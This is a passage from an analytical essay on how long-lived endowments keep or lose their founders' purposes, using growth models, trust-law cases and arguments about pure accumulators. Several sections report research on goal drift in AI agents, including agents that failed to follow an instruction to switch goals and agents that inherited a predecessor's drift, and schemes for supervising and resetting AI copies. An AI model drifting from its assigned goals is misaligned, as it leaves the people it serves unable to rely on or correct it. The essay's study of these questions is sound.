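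Let p be the share of all wealth that is patient. Total wealth outgrows impatient wealth by sp, because a share p of it is patient. Patient wealth therefore outgrows the total by s − sp, or s(1 − p), before any losses. This is a case of the replicator equation, which biologists use for the spread of traits and Crawford for the spread of values. Subtracting the losses gives

dp/dt = p[s(1 − p) − m]

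The share stops changing when s(1 − p) equals m, so it settles at

p = 1 − m/s

With s at 1% and m at 0.2%, patient holders end up with 80% of wealth. Some of them lose their thrift every year, but the wealth of the rest grows fast enough to make up for the loss. If m is larger than s, it grows too slowly to do so, and the patient share falls to zero.

That could easily happen to families. If they lose their thrift after about 75 years on average, m is 1.3%, and an advantage of one percentage point is too small. But if the impatient spent 8% of their wealth a year, as the board does with Wendt's fund, s would be 7%, and the patient would still hold about 81% of wealth.

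In this model, a holder's purpose does not affect how fast their wealth grows or how often they lose their saving rule, so only purpose drift changes the share of patient wealth that still serves its original purpose. Patient holders change their purpose at a yearly rate h and never return to the original one, so after t years that share is e^(−ht). The table uses an h of 0.5% and starts with patient holders owning 10% of all wealth.

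| Years | Patient share of all wealth | Share of patient wealth serving its original purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100% |
| 100 | 19% | 61% |
| 200 | 33% | 37% |
| 500 | 71% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 0.7% |

After a thousand years, about 80% of wealth is patient, but only about 0.7% of that still serves its original purpose. A lower h would only delay this decline. If h were 0.1% a year, 37% of patient wealth would still serve its original purpose after a thousand years, but less than 1% would after five thousand.

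This supports reading (a) of the question about accumulation, in which the saving rule stays constant while purposes change. Every holder in year 600 may be saving sincerely for a cathedral or a cure. The saving rule can persist even if it is as easy to lose as a purpose. Suppose that m is also 0.5%. Without any difference in growth, only 0.7% of the original patient wealth would still be patient after a thousand years, the same as the proportion that was still faithful. With a growth difference s of 1%, patient wealth settles at half of the total, because holders who lose the saving rule grow their wealth more slowly than those who keep it. Changing purpose does not slow a holder's growth, so selection does not counter the drift in purposes.

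The model does not support reading (b), in which the holders become pure accumulators. In its equations, wanting wealth for its own sake is just another purpose, so the wealth of a board of misers that reinvests 99% of its capital grows exactly as fast as that of Wendt's faithful trustees. Misers could become common if holders turned into misers more often than they turned back, but faster growth would not be the cause.

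They could also become common by luck. Suppose that a hundred patient funds have the same average growth, and that each fund's yearly return varies independently by about 15 percentage points. After a thousand years, a fund whose luck was one standard deviation better than the median would be about 115 times as rich as the median fund, and the luckiest fund might own most of the wealth. If that fund belonged to misers, a historian could easily mistake its luck for an effect of their miserliness.

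In an earlier version of their paper, Stefanski and Trew (2020) ran experiments that show why the losses have to be continual to matter. They made 1% of a typical dynasty suddenly less patient. These people had fewer children than their relatives and soon became a negligible part of the population. When the same number became as patient as the model allows, their descendants dominated the economy within a thousand years. A single lapse from patience therefore has little lasting effect, but one fund that becomes unusually patient can transform the distribution of wealth.

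### Purposes that are hard to leave

A purpose can spread without making anyone richer if holders adopt it more often than they abandon it. Suppose that holders who adopt one particular purpose never give it up. Other patient holders change purpose at 0.5% a year, and one in ten of those who change adopts this one. It then gains 0.05% of the remaining patient wealth each year. Its share of patient wealth rises from zero to 39% after a thousand years and 78% after three thousand, although its funds save and invest just as the others do.

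Perfect stickiness is an extreme assumption. If holders also abandoned the purpose at 0.05% a year, its share would settle at half, which would still be remarkable for a purpose that only one in ten drifting holders chooses.

People may well hold on to the goal of accumulation, especially if Allport was right that they keep striving for what they can never finish. But members of a religious order that expels doubters, or of a family devoted to its own name, might hold on to their purposes even more firmly. If persistence decides which purposes spread, selection favours any purpose that people keep and others adopt, and the love of wealth is only one candidate.

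Crawford makes a similar point by counting followers instead of dollars. In one simulation, people who care about the distant future and share Christiano's values start as 1% of the population, and a group of fanatics starts as 0.2%. At each step the first group multiplies by 1.5, the fanatics by 1.8 and everybody else not at all. The first group rises to just over 20% of the population, then declines as the fanatics overtake it. Crawford concedes that no fanatical group is likely to keep such an advantage indefinitely, so the numbers are only an illustration. Crawford's explanation of why fanatics succeed is more persuasive. Fanatics offer a simple message and a strong sense of belonging, which help them recruit and keep members when people are frightened, but comparing the returns on each group's funds would not reveal these advantages.

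Converts can also bring money. A purpose that attracts gifts, as the Catholic Church's did after it lost its lands, can gain wealth beyond what its investments earn. The accounts would show faster growth, but that growth would come from the purpose's appeal and not from its holders' thrift.

### What the result depends on

The two-trait model assumes that all purposes allow the same growth. This is doubtful even if every holder is equally patient, because some purposes rule out profitable investments. Guarding costs also break the assumption, since a lineage that pays to keep its successors loyal has less to reinvest. Competitors that wanted only growth would break it too, because they would spend nothing on anything else.

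The model also assumes that holders inherit the two traits independently, but holders with some purposes, such as Wendt's, stop saving once they achieve them. Suppose that each such holder has a 0.3% chance of succeeding each year. Relative to wealth held for open-ended purposes, their wealth will shrink by 26% in a century and by 95% in a thousand years, even if no trustee ever changes goals. Selection on wealth therefore favours open-ended goals, such as accumulating money, relieving poverty or glorifying God, over goals that people can achieve.

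A purpose can also protect the saving rule. If the Puritans Weber described saved because their faith required it, families that kept the faith would have grown richer than families that lost it and stopped saving. Their religion would then have spread along with their wealth, at least until their descendants learned to save without it.

Property must be reasonably secure, though a single disaster matters less than repeated seizures. Stefanski and Trew also simulated a revolution that divides all capital equally in 2025. Inequality drops to zero, but patient families soon start buying capital back from impatient ones, and inequality then rises slightly above where it would have been without the revolution. If governments instead confiscated and spent 0.5% of patient wealth each year, the effect would be the same as adding 0.5% to m. With s still at 1%, the patient share would fall from 80%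 to 30%. If governments seized wealth only from holders whose purposes they disliked, the share of wealth devoted to those purposes would shrink, however patient the holders were.

Finally, the holders in the model never make agreements. Christiano expected people with different long-term aims to bargain, and thought the resulting mixture might be only modestly worse, by his own standards, than getting everything he wanted. Patient holders could promise to protect one another's purposes, which would lower h. Impatient voters could agree to tax large endowments, which would lower s. Any such agreement would have to last for centuries to change the outcome, and the people who had to keep it would be subject to drift too.

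## What it costs to keep a purpose fixed

In the two-trait model, Clara Wendt's faithful trustees earn the same return as a board that prefers concert halls, so neither fund grows faster. But someone has to find, question, monitor and occasionally remove trustees to keep a fund faithful to its purpose, and a lineage that doesn't care what its successors want can skip this work. If that makes it grow faster, competition favours indifference to purpose.

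### Successors that nobody has to check

Christiano argued that a patient philanthropist can do whatever a miser does and spend the money later. This assumes that whoever holds the money later will still want what the philanthropist wanted. Wendt has to make sure of that, but a founder who would be happy with any rich and powerful successor does not.

The difference matters whenever someone or something new takes control of wealth. A growing fund may open an office abroad, place a billion dollars with an outside manager or merge with a larger foundation. A software agent may copy itself and let the copies redesign themselves. Each time, Wendt's trustees would have to ask whether the newcomers would stay devoted to the cure. Because they couldn't always tell, they would turn down some profitable offers that an indifferent lineage would accept.

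Countries that founded colonies took a similar risk. Many colonies broke away, so a government that cared only about loyalty might have founded none. Yet some of those that broke away became very powerful and spread the parent country's language and laws across a continent. Individuals face a milder version of this choice. Someone with a strict faith may avoid university for fear of losing their faith, and will probably earn less than someone who doesn't mind if their beliefs change.

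This kind of caution never appears in the accounts, but it can be expensive. A fund that can double every 18 years by taking on new managers can grow by about 3.85% a year, compounded continuously. If the trustees spend an extra year vetting people before each doubling, growth falls by 0.2 percentage points, to 3.65%. The loss is far larger in a rush for new territory or a new industry. If rivals can double every year, a month of vetting before each doubling cuts the growth rate from about 69% to 64%. Indifferent lineages should therefore gain most when there is a lot of unclaimed wealth to seize, and least in a settled economy.

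Christiano faced a related objection soon after he published his argument. Even if people can build agents whose values never change, those agents may be too inefficient to survive against rivals with other designs. He replied that a competitor who can't reason about the future looks weak in the long run, and could win only by doing something irreversible, such as killing everyone else. That is a good answer for short-sighted rivals, but it doesn't address a rival that plans centuries ahead and doesn't mind who inherits its wealth.

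Dickens suggested that organisations that avoid value drift will gain power over those that don't. The reader who brought up the Catholic Church disagreed, pointing out that sharks have changed very little without coming to dominate the world. They outlasted the ancestors of mammals but lost ground to the descendants. In the same way, a loyal organisation may outlive its old rivals and then face new ones that don't bear what the reader called "value-integrity costs". Dickens then narrowed the claim to organisations that avoid drift and also spend slowly. But the advantage then comes entirely from the slow spending. An organisation that drifted and spent just as slowly would gain as much, or slightly more if it saved money by not guarding against drift.

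History offers some evidence that guarding values is a burden, since the most powerful countries today are not the ones that try hardest to make their citizens think alike. This evidence is weak because those countries also differ from stricter ones in trade, geography and much else. Even if guarding values is a burden, the most careless lineage doesn't necessarily win. A lineage that took no care over its successors would soon have nothing in common with them, not even thrift.

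### What a founder should pay

Suppose Wendt's trustees could stop purpose drift completely by giving up 0.2% of the fund a year, which is $2,000 in the first year. This guarding cost, k, lowers the fund's growth from 4% a year to 3.8%. Relative to unguarded funds, its share of wealth falls to e^(−kt) of its starting level, which is 82% after a century and 13.5% after a thousand years. An unguarded fund keeps its whole share, but if h is 0.5% a year, it has only a 0.7% chance of still being faithful after a thousand years. On average, guarding leaves twenty times as much money for the cure by then, so Wendt should pay for it.

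Guarded funds grow more slowly than unguarded ones. Suppose that half of all patient wealth starts out guarded and half unguarded. After a thousand years, the unguarded funds own 88% of the total, but nearly all of them have changed their purpose. The guarded funds own about 95% of the money still used as its founders wanted.

Guarding is worthwhile for the founder whenever k is smaller than the drift it prevents. Preventing all drift will often cost more than it saves. Suppose that each 0.05% a year spent on guarding halves the remaining drift. Three rounds cost 0.15% and reduce h from 0.5% to about 0.06%, so the founder loses a total of about 0.21% a year. A fourth round would cost another 0.05% but prevent only 0.03% of drift. Even a founder who cares only about the cure should therefore accept some drift. Nobody has measured k for a real endowment, and the best estimates of h are rough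 guesses, so a founder would have trouble knowing when to stop.

Drift can also slow a fund's growth even if the founder pays nothing for guards against it. A founder who expects drift will spend sooner, which lowers the fund's growth by h/η under the growth formula. The table compares three funds, each with a return of 5%, a δ of 1% and an η of 1. The third fund's boards keep spending early even after they change the fund's purpose, because each board fears that its successors will betray its aims.

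| How the fund treats drift | Yearly growth | Wealth after 1,000 years, relative to the fund that ignores drift | Average amount still serving the original purpose, on the same scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 4% | 100% | 0.7% |
| Guards against it at 0.2% a year | 3.8% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Fears it and spends early | 3.5% | 0.7% | 0.005% |

An anxious founder's fund grows faster if she hires guards, because they cost 0.2% a year and without them she would spend an extra 0.5%. A fund whose founder ignores drift still grows fastest. If η is 2, the gaps are smaller, and after a thousand years the guarded fund has 37% as much as the fund whose founder ignores drift, while the early spender's fund has 8% as much.

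The early spender's money paid for research while the trustees were still loyal, but selection on wealth depends only on what is left. A founder can avoid this disadvantage by fixing the spending rate in the deed, as Wendt did, so that trustees reinvest 99% of the capital however worried they are. She can also divide the money among many independent holders, which removes the reason to spend early if η is 1.

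### Charters and courts

The most obvious safeguard is a deed that names the purpose and a court that will enforce it. This can work very well. In 1975 Beryl Buck, a California widow, left oil shares then worth about $10 million to charity in Marin County, one of the richest counties in the United States. A takeover soon raised their value to more than $250 million, and the foundation that managed the gift asked a court to let it spend some of the money on poorer people in neighbouring counties. County officials fought the request, and the court rejected it in 1986. The money stayed with the purpose Buck had chosen, though it might well have done more good elsewhere.

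Marin County had a great deal to lose and could afford lawyers. Most of Wendt's beneficiaries haven't been born yet and can't sue her trustees. A state attorney general could sue for them, but would first have to notice that the research had drifted from the disease, and then persuade a judge that it had drifted too far.

Courts can also change a purpose. Under the doctrine of cy-près (Norman French for "as near"), a judge can redirect a charitable gift whose purpose has become impossible or impracticable. The new purpose is supposed to be close to what the donor wanted, as the court tried to ensure with Thomas Betton's ransom money. If genetic screening one day prevented anyone from being born with Wendt's disease, a cure would have no patients, and a judge would have to guess whether she would have preferred research on other muscle diseases or help for families who carry the gene.

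English law goes further and allows a change when the original purpose is no longer a suitable and effective use of the money. A judge in 2300 would decide what is suitable by the standards of 2300. The court would therefore protect the fund from drift in its trustees' values but still let its purpose change with society's values, though probably more slowly.

A judge's discretion depends partly on how precise the deed is. If it is as vague as the Ford Foundation's charter, the judge has little to enforce. If it is very precise, it will become obsolete sooner and give the trustees grounds to ask for a change. Wendt could name a person or a committee to interpret the deed, but she would need to find loyal successors for them as well.

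Legislatures have often been suspicious of founders who try to control wealth for a very long time. Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, told his trustees to let the income from his fortune accumulate until all his sons and grandsons then living had died. Alarmed, Parliament passed a law in 1800 to stop others from copying him. His trust went ahead, but lawsuits and poor management used up so much of the money that his descendants received little more in the 1850s than he had left. At 4% a year, the fortune would have grown more than tenfold in that time. Not all of the loss came from following his instructions, but a founder who paid close to 4% a year to prevent 0.5% of drift would do much better to accept the drift.

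The older common-law rule against perpetuities limits how long a founder can control who will own private property, usually to the lifetime of someone already alive plus 21 years. Several American states have abolished the rule or greatly extended the period, and it mostly doesn't apply to charities. But English law still generally prevents a deed from requiring a charity to accumulate its income for more than 21 years. Wendt's English trustees could keep pursuing the cure forever, but she couldn't force them to keep reinvesting the income for centuries.

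### Choosing loyal successors

A founder who can't rely on a court can try to make sure the right people take over. But candidates who don't share the purpose have a good reason to pretend they do. Suppose one candidate in ten cares about Wendt's disease. An interview passes 90% of those who care and 20% of those who don't, because the second group has also read the deed. Then only a third of those who pass care about the disease.

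Requiring three independent interviewers to approve each candidate would raise the share of those passing who care from a third to 91%, but the fund would have to see about 12 candidates for each post instead of four. In practice, a candidate who can fool one interviewer can probably fool the others, so the true share would be between a third and 91%.

Strict tests of loyalty also leave fewer skilled people to choose from. If only eight of a hundred candidates pass all three interviews, the fund has to pick the best of eight instead of the best of a hundred. If skill follows a bell curve and is unrelated to loyalty, the best of eight is on average about 1.1 standard deviations less skilled. If each standard deviation of skill adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly return, the fund loses about 0.2% a year, as much as the whole guarding cost in Wendt's example. The assumed effect of skill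 on returns may well be too generous to professional investors.

The interviewers will also have successors, and their standards can drift, as they can in any staff that hires people like itself. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that improve themselves, raises the same problem for software. If a system changes how it chooses its successors, its designers have to recheck any guarantee that relied on the old method. Formal proofs show that certain idealised agents would preserve their goals when they modify themselves, but the survey treats long sequences of changes to real systems as an open problem.

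### Copies that don't decay

A lineage of software agents might not have to search for loyal successors, because it could copy the loyal agents it already has. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) considers a future in which AI can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. It argues that people could then build institutions that would faithfully pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. It does not predict that anyone will do so.

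Storing the goal is the easy part of keeping it fixed. A computer can keep several copies of each piece of data, compare them regularly and correct any that differ from the majority. If each copy has a 1% chance of going wrong between checks, the chance that most of them go wrong is about one in 3,400 with three copies and one in 100,000 with five. This works only if the copies fail independently, so Finnveden and colleagues would spread them around the world to keep a single accident from destroying them all.

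An institution could even store a mind that understands the goal. Wendt could spend years discussing her disease with an AI adviser, and trustees in 2400 could ask a fresh copy of that adviser what she would have wanted. By contrast, the people who wrote the Bible left only a text, so nobody can ask them about a technology invented last year.

But error correction protects only against accidental damage. An agent that changes its mind after reading new research has made no copying error. If its goals are mixed up with everything else it knows, as human goals seem to be, learning can shift them. The adviser might learn that doctors no longer consider Wendt's disease a single condition, and would then have to decide what counts as curing it.

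Finnveden and colleagues suggest several ways to limit this drift. The institution could start a new copy of the adviser for each difficult question, so that no copy has time to drift. It could tell several copies the facts in different orders and see whether they agree. It could also have less-informed copies supervise better-informed ones, and regularly reset working agents to an earlier state that had passed every test. As a last resort, it could stop investigating new philosophical ideas, or even halt its own technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate practically all the internal drift it wanted to, though they can't rule out every source.

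These methods would put a lineage with competitors at a serious disadvantage. Finnveden and colleagues mostly have in mind an institution that already dominates the world, which can use slow and inefficient methods because it can stop everyone else from using faster ones. A fund that froze its own technology while its rivals kept improving theirs would soon be poor. The argument about successors concerns who wins this competition, while Finnveden and colleagues' case is strongest for a holder that has already won it.

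Freezing a fund's purpose completely would also block changes that the founder would have welcomed. Suppose again that boards change a fund's purpose at 1% a year and that Wendt would have approved of half the changes. Suppose too that each change she would have approved of doubles the good the money does by her standards. On average, those changes are worth 0.5% a year to her. If guards who cost 0.2% a year blocked every change, she would give up 0.7% a year to prevent 0.5% of drift.

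Researchers have begun to measure drift in AI agents built on language models, though only over very short periods. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) told agents running a simulated investment fund to reduce emissions, but to pursue profit first as a means to that end. When told to switch back, most of the agents failed to sell some of their profitable but polluting shares, and they did worse the longer they had pursued profit. The best agent stuck to its goal almost perfectly over more than 100,000 tokens (fragments of words). In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found that nearly all the newer models they tested resisted thirty simulated quarters of pressure to abandon their goal, but many of them drifted when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo,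 Gibson and colleagues (2026) report that coding agents were generally quicker to drop an instruction that conflicted with values such as security than one that agreed with them, so h may depend heavily on the purpose. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let models rewrite their own instructions. In one run their stated values survived 100 rewrites, but the experiment tested what the models wrote, not what they did. None of these experiments gives a usable estimate of h for a lineage that lasts centuries. Even if a simulated quarter counted as a real one, ten runs of thirty quarters without any drift would still be compatible with a drift rate of 4% a year.

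### When loyalty is cheap

Wendt's guarded fund falls so far behind because it pays 0.2% every year for a thousand years. A single payment would do much less harm. If she could buy permanent loyalty for 20% of the fund, the fund would lose a fifth of its relative share at the start and nothing after that. At 0.2% a year, it would lose as much in about 112 years and then keep losing.

The cost could also fall over time. If k started at 0.2% and halved every century, the fund would lose at most about a quarter of its relative share, however long the competition lasted. Finnveden and colleagues expect something like this for an institution run by AI, because much of the cost of making it stable would be fixed. Once the institution had built a reliable way to check its agents, it might become far more stable for little extra money.

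Some human safeguards have fixed costs too. If a lawyer charges $2,000 a year after inflation to inspect Wendt's grants, that is 0.2% of the fund in the first year but only about 0.004% after a century of growth. Over the fund's whole life, the lawyer costs no more than a single payment of 5% of the fund at the start. But a $50 million fund makes more grants than a $1 million fund and is a more tempting target for anyone who wants to redirect it, so the same lawyer might no longer be able to protect it.

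The indifferent lineage also has to check more than the argument implies. It may not care whether its successors want a cure or concert halls, but it will stop growing if they spend everything, steal the money or leave to set up a rival fund. Pure accumulators have to be even more careful. They would regard a trustee who planned to spend the whole fund on a cure in 2400 as a traitor, but he might reinvest 99% of the capital every year until then. To detect him, they would have to find out what he ultimately wants, which is what Wendt's interviewers find so difficult.

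Competition therefore depends on the extra cost of checking purposes, beyond the checks that any lasting lineage needs. Suppose that every successful lineage spends 0.15% a year checking that its successors are honest and thrifty, and that Wendt's fund spends 0.2% checking that they are also devoted to the cure. Her fund then falls behind by only 0.05% a year. After a thousand years, it still has 61% of its original relative share, instead of 13.5%.

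Some safeguards may pay for themselves by also protecting the saving rule. An annual visitor who reads the grant reports will also see the accounts, and a trustee who believes in the cure has a reason to resist colleagues who want to spend the capital on something else. Suppose that unguarded funds lose their saving rule at a rate of 0.5% a year, and that guarding costs 0.2% a year but reduces that rate to 0.2%. Guarded funds then lose a total of 0.4% a year, and after a thousand years they would hold about 2.7 times as much patient wealth as unguarded funds that started with the same amount. Selection on wealth would then favour guarding, so loyalty to the original purpose would spread along with saving.

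This requires the same guards to be good at checking both spending and loyalty to the cure, and spending is much easier to check. A lineage that dismissed its biologists and kept its auditors would save most of what it spends on guarding and still protect most of its wealth.

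## Whether lineages that only accumulate win in the end

A lineage that keeps its auditors and dismisses its biologists may still plan to spend its money on something. A pure accumulator has no such plan. This gave it no advantage in the two-trait model, but several writers expect long competition to leave most resources with holders that have no further use for them. They write mainly about evolution, artificial minds and the settlement of space, but their reasoning would apply to any endowment that lasted long enough.

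### Wanting more for its own sake

In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Robin Hanson argues that evolution selects creatures that leave many descendants in the long run, so their beliefs and desires together have to make them act roughly as if that were their aim. Few people consciously have this aim. They have many separate desires, such as hunger and love for their children, that worked well enough where their ancestors lived. As the world changes, those desires might no longer lead to more descendants, but a creature that knew it wanted descendants could work out how to have them. Hanson therefore predicts that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will know that they simply value having more descendants.

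He expects this under almost any social order. If mobs punish people who break their norms, selection will favour those who please the mob. If a world government decides who may reproduce, selection will favour those who gain influence over that government.

A lineage that wants descendants isn't quite a pure accumulator, since it would spend wealth on raising more heirs. For an endowment, reproducing and accumulating are nearly the same aim, because it has to gain capital before it can set up a second endowment like itself.

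The step from behaviour to motive is doubtful. Selection acts on what holders do, and a patient holder that wants to build a cathedral in 500 years can adapt to new circumstances as cleverly as one that wants only to multiply. Hanson himself says that there may be many equilibria, and that in some of them maximising reproduction would also serve other values, but he doubts that anyone could maintain such an equilibrium for long.

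Nick Land's claim that all final values are exaggerated instrumental ones leads to a different winner. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, defends a version of it. Orthogonality is the thesis that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The essay accepts that a brilliant mind devoted to making paperclips could exist, and it doesn't expect intelligent minds to be kind. But it denies that such a mind would stay devoted to paperclips if it improved itself and competed with others. It argues that selection turns means into ends, and that intelligence is the most useful means because it improves all the others, so the winners should come to want more intelligence for its own sake.

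Part of the argument is that keeping a specific goal uses up resources. Humans think of a paperclip as a piece of bent wire, but a mind that thinks in terms of some future physics would have to keep translating "paperclip" into its new concepts. A rival that wanted only greater capability would have less to translate. The essay doesn't estimate how much wealth translation would use, and the amount matters a great deal. If it took a millionth of a holder's wealth each year, the holder's wealth relative to the rival's would fall by only 0.1% in a thousand years, but by 63% in a million.

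Land's account of where values come from also supports variety at least as well as convergence. The essay's examples of what human desires have turned into include monasteries, category theory and people who ruin their lives over chess. These may have grown out of drives that once helped somebody survive, but few are good ways to accumulate anything.

The essay lists five findings that would count against it:

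- More capable AI models keep their literal training targets even when their concepts change radically.
- Systems that modify themselves protect arbitrary inherited goals without starting to value open options in general.
- Agents that pursue intelligence routinely lose to agents with narrow, rigid goals in complex environments.
- Reflection doesn't tend to unsettle parochial goals, in people or in AI systems.
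- A single dominant power locks in a trivial goal before selection can act.

The existing experiments on AI agents barely test these. In one, a model's stated values survived 100 rewrites of its own instructions, which is weak evidence for the second, but the model had no competitors and its concepts didn't change. The third would be the most useful to test, and a reader's comment suggests one reason to doubt it. Ants are enormously successful without much intelligence, and huge numbers of simple, quickly changing agents might beat a few clever ones. The essay's author replied that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt.

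The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the word "locusts" for holders that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, though he has since regretted the word because it makes them sound like pests. He suspects that there is a gradient toward such values. A holder that starts to value something useful for its own sake may gain a small advantage, and its successors may gain a little more by valuing it more strongly.

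Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether the future will go well, gives an example of how this could work. Alice wants to own as many books as possible, while Bob buys books only because it is useful to be well read. Alice will probably end up with far more books. But Bob stops buying because he has enough, whereas a founder who wants to relieve as much poverty as possible never has enough money, so she has as much reason as a miser to pursue the next dollar. Lineages that only accumulate should therefore have a large advantage over holders with modest purposes, but might have almost none over those with unlimited ones.

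### The date when a purpose has to be paid for

Even a founder with an unlimited purpose has to spend the money at some point for the purpose to get anything, while a lineage that only accumulates never has to. Hanson made an early version of this point about space settlers in *The Great Filter*, writing that those who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate become outnumbered.

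Suppose four founders and a miser each put $1 million into a fund that grows by 2% a year after inflation. The founders' deeds require their trustees to spend everything in years 100, 200, 300 and 400 respectively. The miser's deed sets no date for spending. All the trustees are loyal and equally good at investing.

| Year | What happens | Miser's fund | Miser's share of the money that is left |
|---|---|---|---|
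| 0 | All five funds start | $1 million | 20% |
| 100 | The first fund spends $7.2 million on a cathedral | $7.2 million | 25% |
| 200 | The second spends $52 million on hospitals | $52 million | 33% |
| 300 | The third spends $380 million on a university | $380 million | 50% |
| 400 | The fourth spends $2.8 billion on curing a disease | $2.8 billion | 100% |

The miser ends up with everything, even though the miser's wealth never grows faster than anyone else's. Adding more founders or moving their dates back by a thousand years would only delay this.

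People whose purposes need some money every year fall behind sooner. Wendt's fund earns 5% and spends 1%, so a miser who earned 5% and spent nothing would be 2.6 times as rich after a century. If such misers started with 1% of all wealth, they would own half of it after about 480 years.

A founder could try to keep up by being more patient. With an η of 1, she should spend a share δ of her fund each year, and δ falls toward zero as she becomes more patient. If she were perfectly patient and feared no drift or disaster, she would always do better to wait another year, so her fund would keep pace with the miser's forever without ever paying to cure anyone. With an η of 2, even a perfectly patient founder would spend 2.5% a year at a return of 5%, so her fund would fall behind.

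She can avoid both outcomes if growth eventually stops, because she can then spend the whole fund without giving up any later growth. Many arguments about space settlement rely on such an end point.

### Leaving the race on purpose

The founder of the second fund in the table got the hospitals she wanted. By her standard, she would have lost only if her trustees had kept the money.

Hanson accepts that people may be content to pursue their current values with whatever resources they can gather. But he says they must then accept that tendencies like theirs will become a declining share of future behaviour. His example is someone who builds a useful bridge at the expense of the family, culture and institutions that made them want to build it. This adds a bridge but leaves fewer people inclined to build them later, and he asks whether civilisation is really better off.

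The answer depends on what the builder wanted. A cure, once found, stays found as long as somebody remembers it, so Wendt can stop competing for wealth without regret. But a founder who wants there always to be people caring for the sick can never finish the job. If her fund spends everything in year 200, there may be nobody to care for the sick in year 300, which is a loss by her own standard.

For purposes of this second kind, Hanson's *For Long-Term Influence, Pick A Side* argues that people who want their generosity to last must substantially support some groups that favour themselves. His example is a community devoted to a particular literary style. The community can't keep the style alive just by reading and praising it, because the style also depends on families that raise readers, firms that feed them and a nation that protects them. If the community helps everyone equally, it does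 less for the groups it depends on, and their rivals may replace them. Even if a founder follows this advice, the groups could drop the generosity and keep the favouritism after a few centuries.

Even a finished work may need protection. Once the other funds have spent their money, the miser can buy the land around a cathedral and perhaps influence over the politicians who protect it. A founder who spends everything on the building leaves no money to defend it, so her success depends on laws or neighbours that will protect it without payment.

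### Copying every move until the end

Christiano and others call the general form of his argument about patience the strategy-stealing assumption, after a proof method in game theory. It assumes that a patient holder can copy everything a rival does until it is time to spend. If it holds, accumulators can't grow their wealth faster than patient holders who plan to spend eventually, though they can still have wealth after those holders have spent theirs.

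Jim Buhler's *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (2023) discusses the claim that some values encourage expansion more than others, so the agents who control the most territory will tend to have those values. Buhler calls this trivially true but is unsure how much it matters, because agents with other values could expand first and pursue their aims later. Also, if a civilisation fixes its values early, selection can act only between civilisations, where there is probably much less room for it than among competitors within one.

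Buhler cites the researcher Carl Shulman, who compared a civilisation that wants to fill the universe with happy people to one that wants only to expand. Shulman argued that the first would expand almost as fast as the second. It would send out the same self-copying probes, with a small addition to their software so that they would produce happy lives once there was nowhere left to go. The extra instructions might slow a probe by a trillionth.

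How much a speed advantage matters depends on how far the race extends. Suppose the two civilisations start ten light-years apart, their probes fly in straight lines, and whoever reaches a star first keeps it. If one is 1% faster, the slower one gets only the stars inside a ball about 500 light-years in radius, and the faster one gets everything outside it. If the difference is one part in a trillion, the ball's radius is 5 trillion light-years. The expansion of the universe puts everything beyond the nearest few billion light-years out of reach, so the two would divide the reachable stars about equally.

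Copying works less well when a holder's purpose forbids the winning move. A fund for the relief of suffering can't match a rival that profits by causing suffering. One of Buhler's readers argues that if there are many routes to the most advanced technology, a holder with scruples can take another one, but if the only route requires something it abhors, less scrupulous holders will dominate. Loyal holders also spend resources guarding their purpose, which indifferent ones don't. And someone who wants expansion only if it is safe will be slower than someone who doesn't ask whether it is safe. Buhler thinks that careful people who joined a reckless project to make it safer would gradually lose their places in it, because they would slow it down.

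Waste is a harder problem. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled a wave of settlers spreading from star to star. He assumed that their values vary, that each colony can act on its own, that nobody can enforce ownership of unsettled stars, and that selection has enough time to determine what happens at the frontier. If settlers there could increase their numbers, some could use the surplus to travel faster instead and pull ahead of the rest. In the end, all the surplus goes into speed. Each colony launches many ships, and on average only one survives to found another colony. The lineages at the frontier never become more numerous, so they win the race without accumulating much.

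Suppose that in the race between the two civilisations, burning 90% of each star system's resources makes expansion 1% faster. If only one side burns, the other is confined to a small ball of space. If both burn, they divide the stars equally, but each can use only 5% of the total resources, instead of the 50% it would have if neither burned. The civilisation that wants happy people should still burn, although it can stop once there are no more stars to reach.

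Nobody knows whether waste on this scale would make expansion any faster. Nothing can travel faster than light, and another of Buhler's readers points out that with good enough engines even mildly expansionist civilisations would travel close to that speed. *Space races*, a paper on how fast a civilisation would settle the universe, notes that Hanson's settlers make short hops over many generations, which gives selection plenty of time to work. Long-range settlement would need few generations, and pressures within the civilisation might then lead to different strategies.

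### Accumulating what?

The goal of a pure accumulator can drift, because the accumulator has to decide what to accumulate and the answer changes. A medieval family might have counted its wealth in acres, its heirs might count theirs in shares, and their successors perhaps in energy or computers. The case for accumulators usually rests on the assumption that their goal is too simple to drift.

Suppose the founder loved land for its own sake, and his trustees keep buying more of it at a return of 2% a year. A fund that started at the same size and earned 5% a year in shares would be worth about 18 times as much after a century. To keep up, the trustees would have to decide that he had really wanted wealth, and that land was only the usual way to hold it at the time. He might have agreed, or he might have seen selling his fields to buy railway shares as a betrayal.

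An instruction to "make the fund as large as possible" has similar problems. A board that measured size in dollars could mistake inflation for growth while the fund lost real value. A board that measured the fund's share of the world's wealth would gain by destroying other people's property, though a board that cared about the absolute amount would not.

Accumulators also differ in their attitudes to risk. A gamble that triples a fund half the time and wipes it out otherwise raises expected wealth by 50%, so a miser who cares only about expected wealth will bet everything, every time. After ten rounds, he has about one chance in a thousand of still having any money. After twenty, a thousand such misers would almost certainly all be ruined. A miser who prefers to be sure of keeping a fortune would outlast them, though he loves money no more than they did.

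The proposed winners also have quite different goals. The descendants Hanson describes would divide a fortune to produce more heirs, while the minds in the April 2026 essay would spend it on thinking. A locust would use it up to reach the next star, and a miser would refuse to part with it. Each would think the others were wasting their wealth. A lineage could drift from one of these goals to another over a few centuries, and competition would correct the drift only if the new goal made the lineage grow more slowly.

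### Rivals nobody can bargain with

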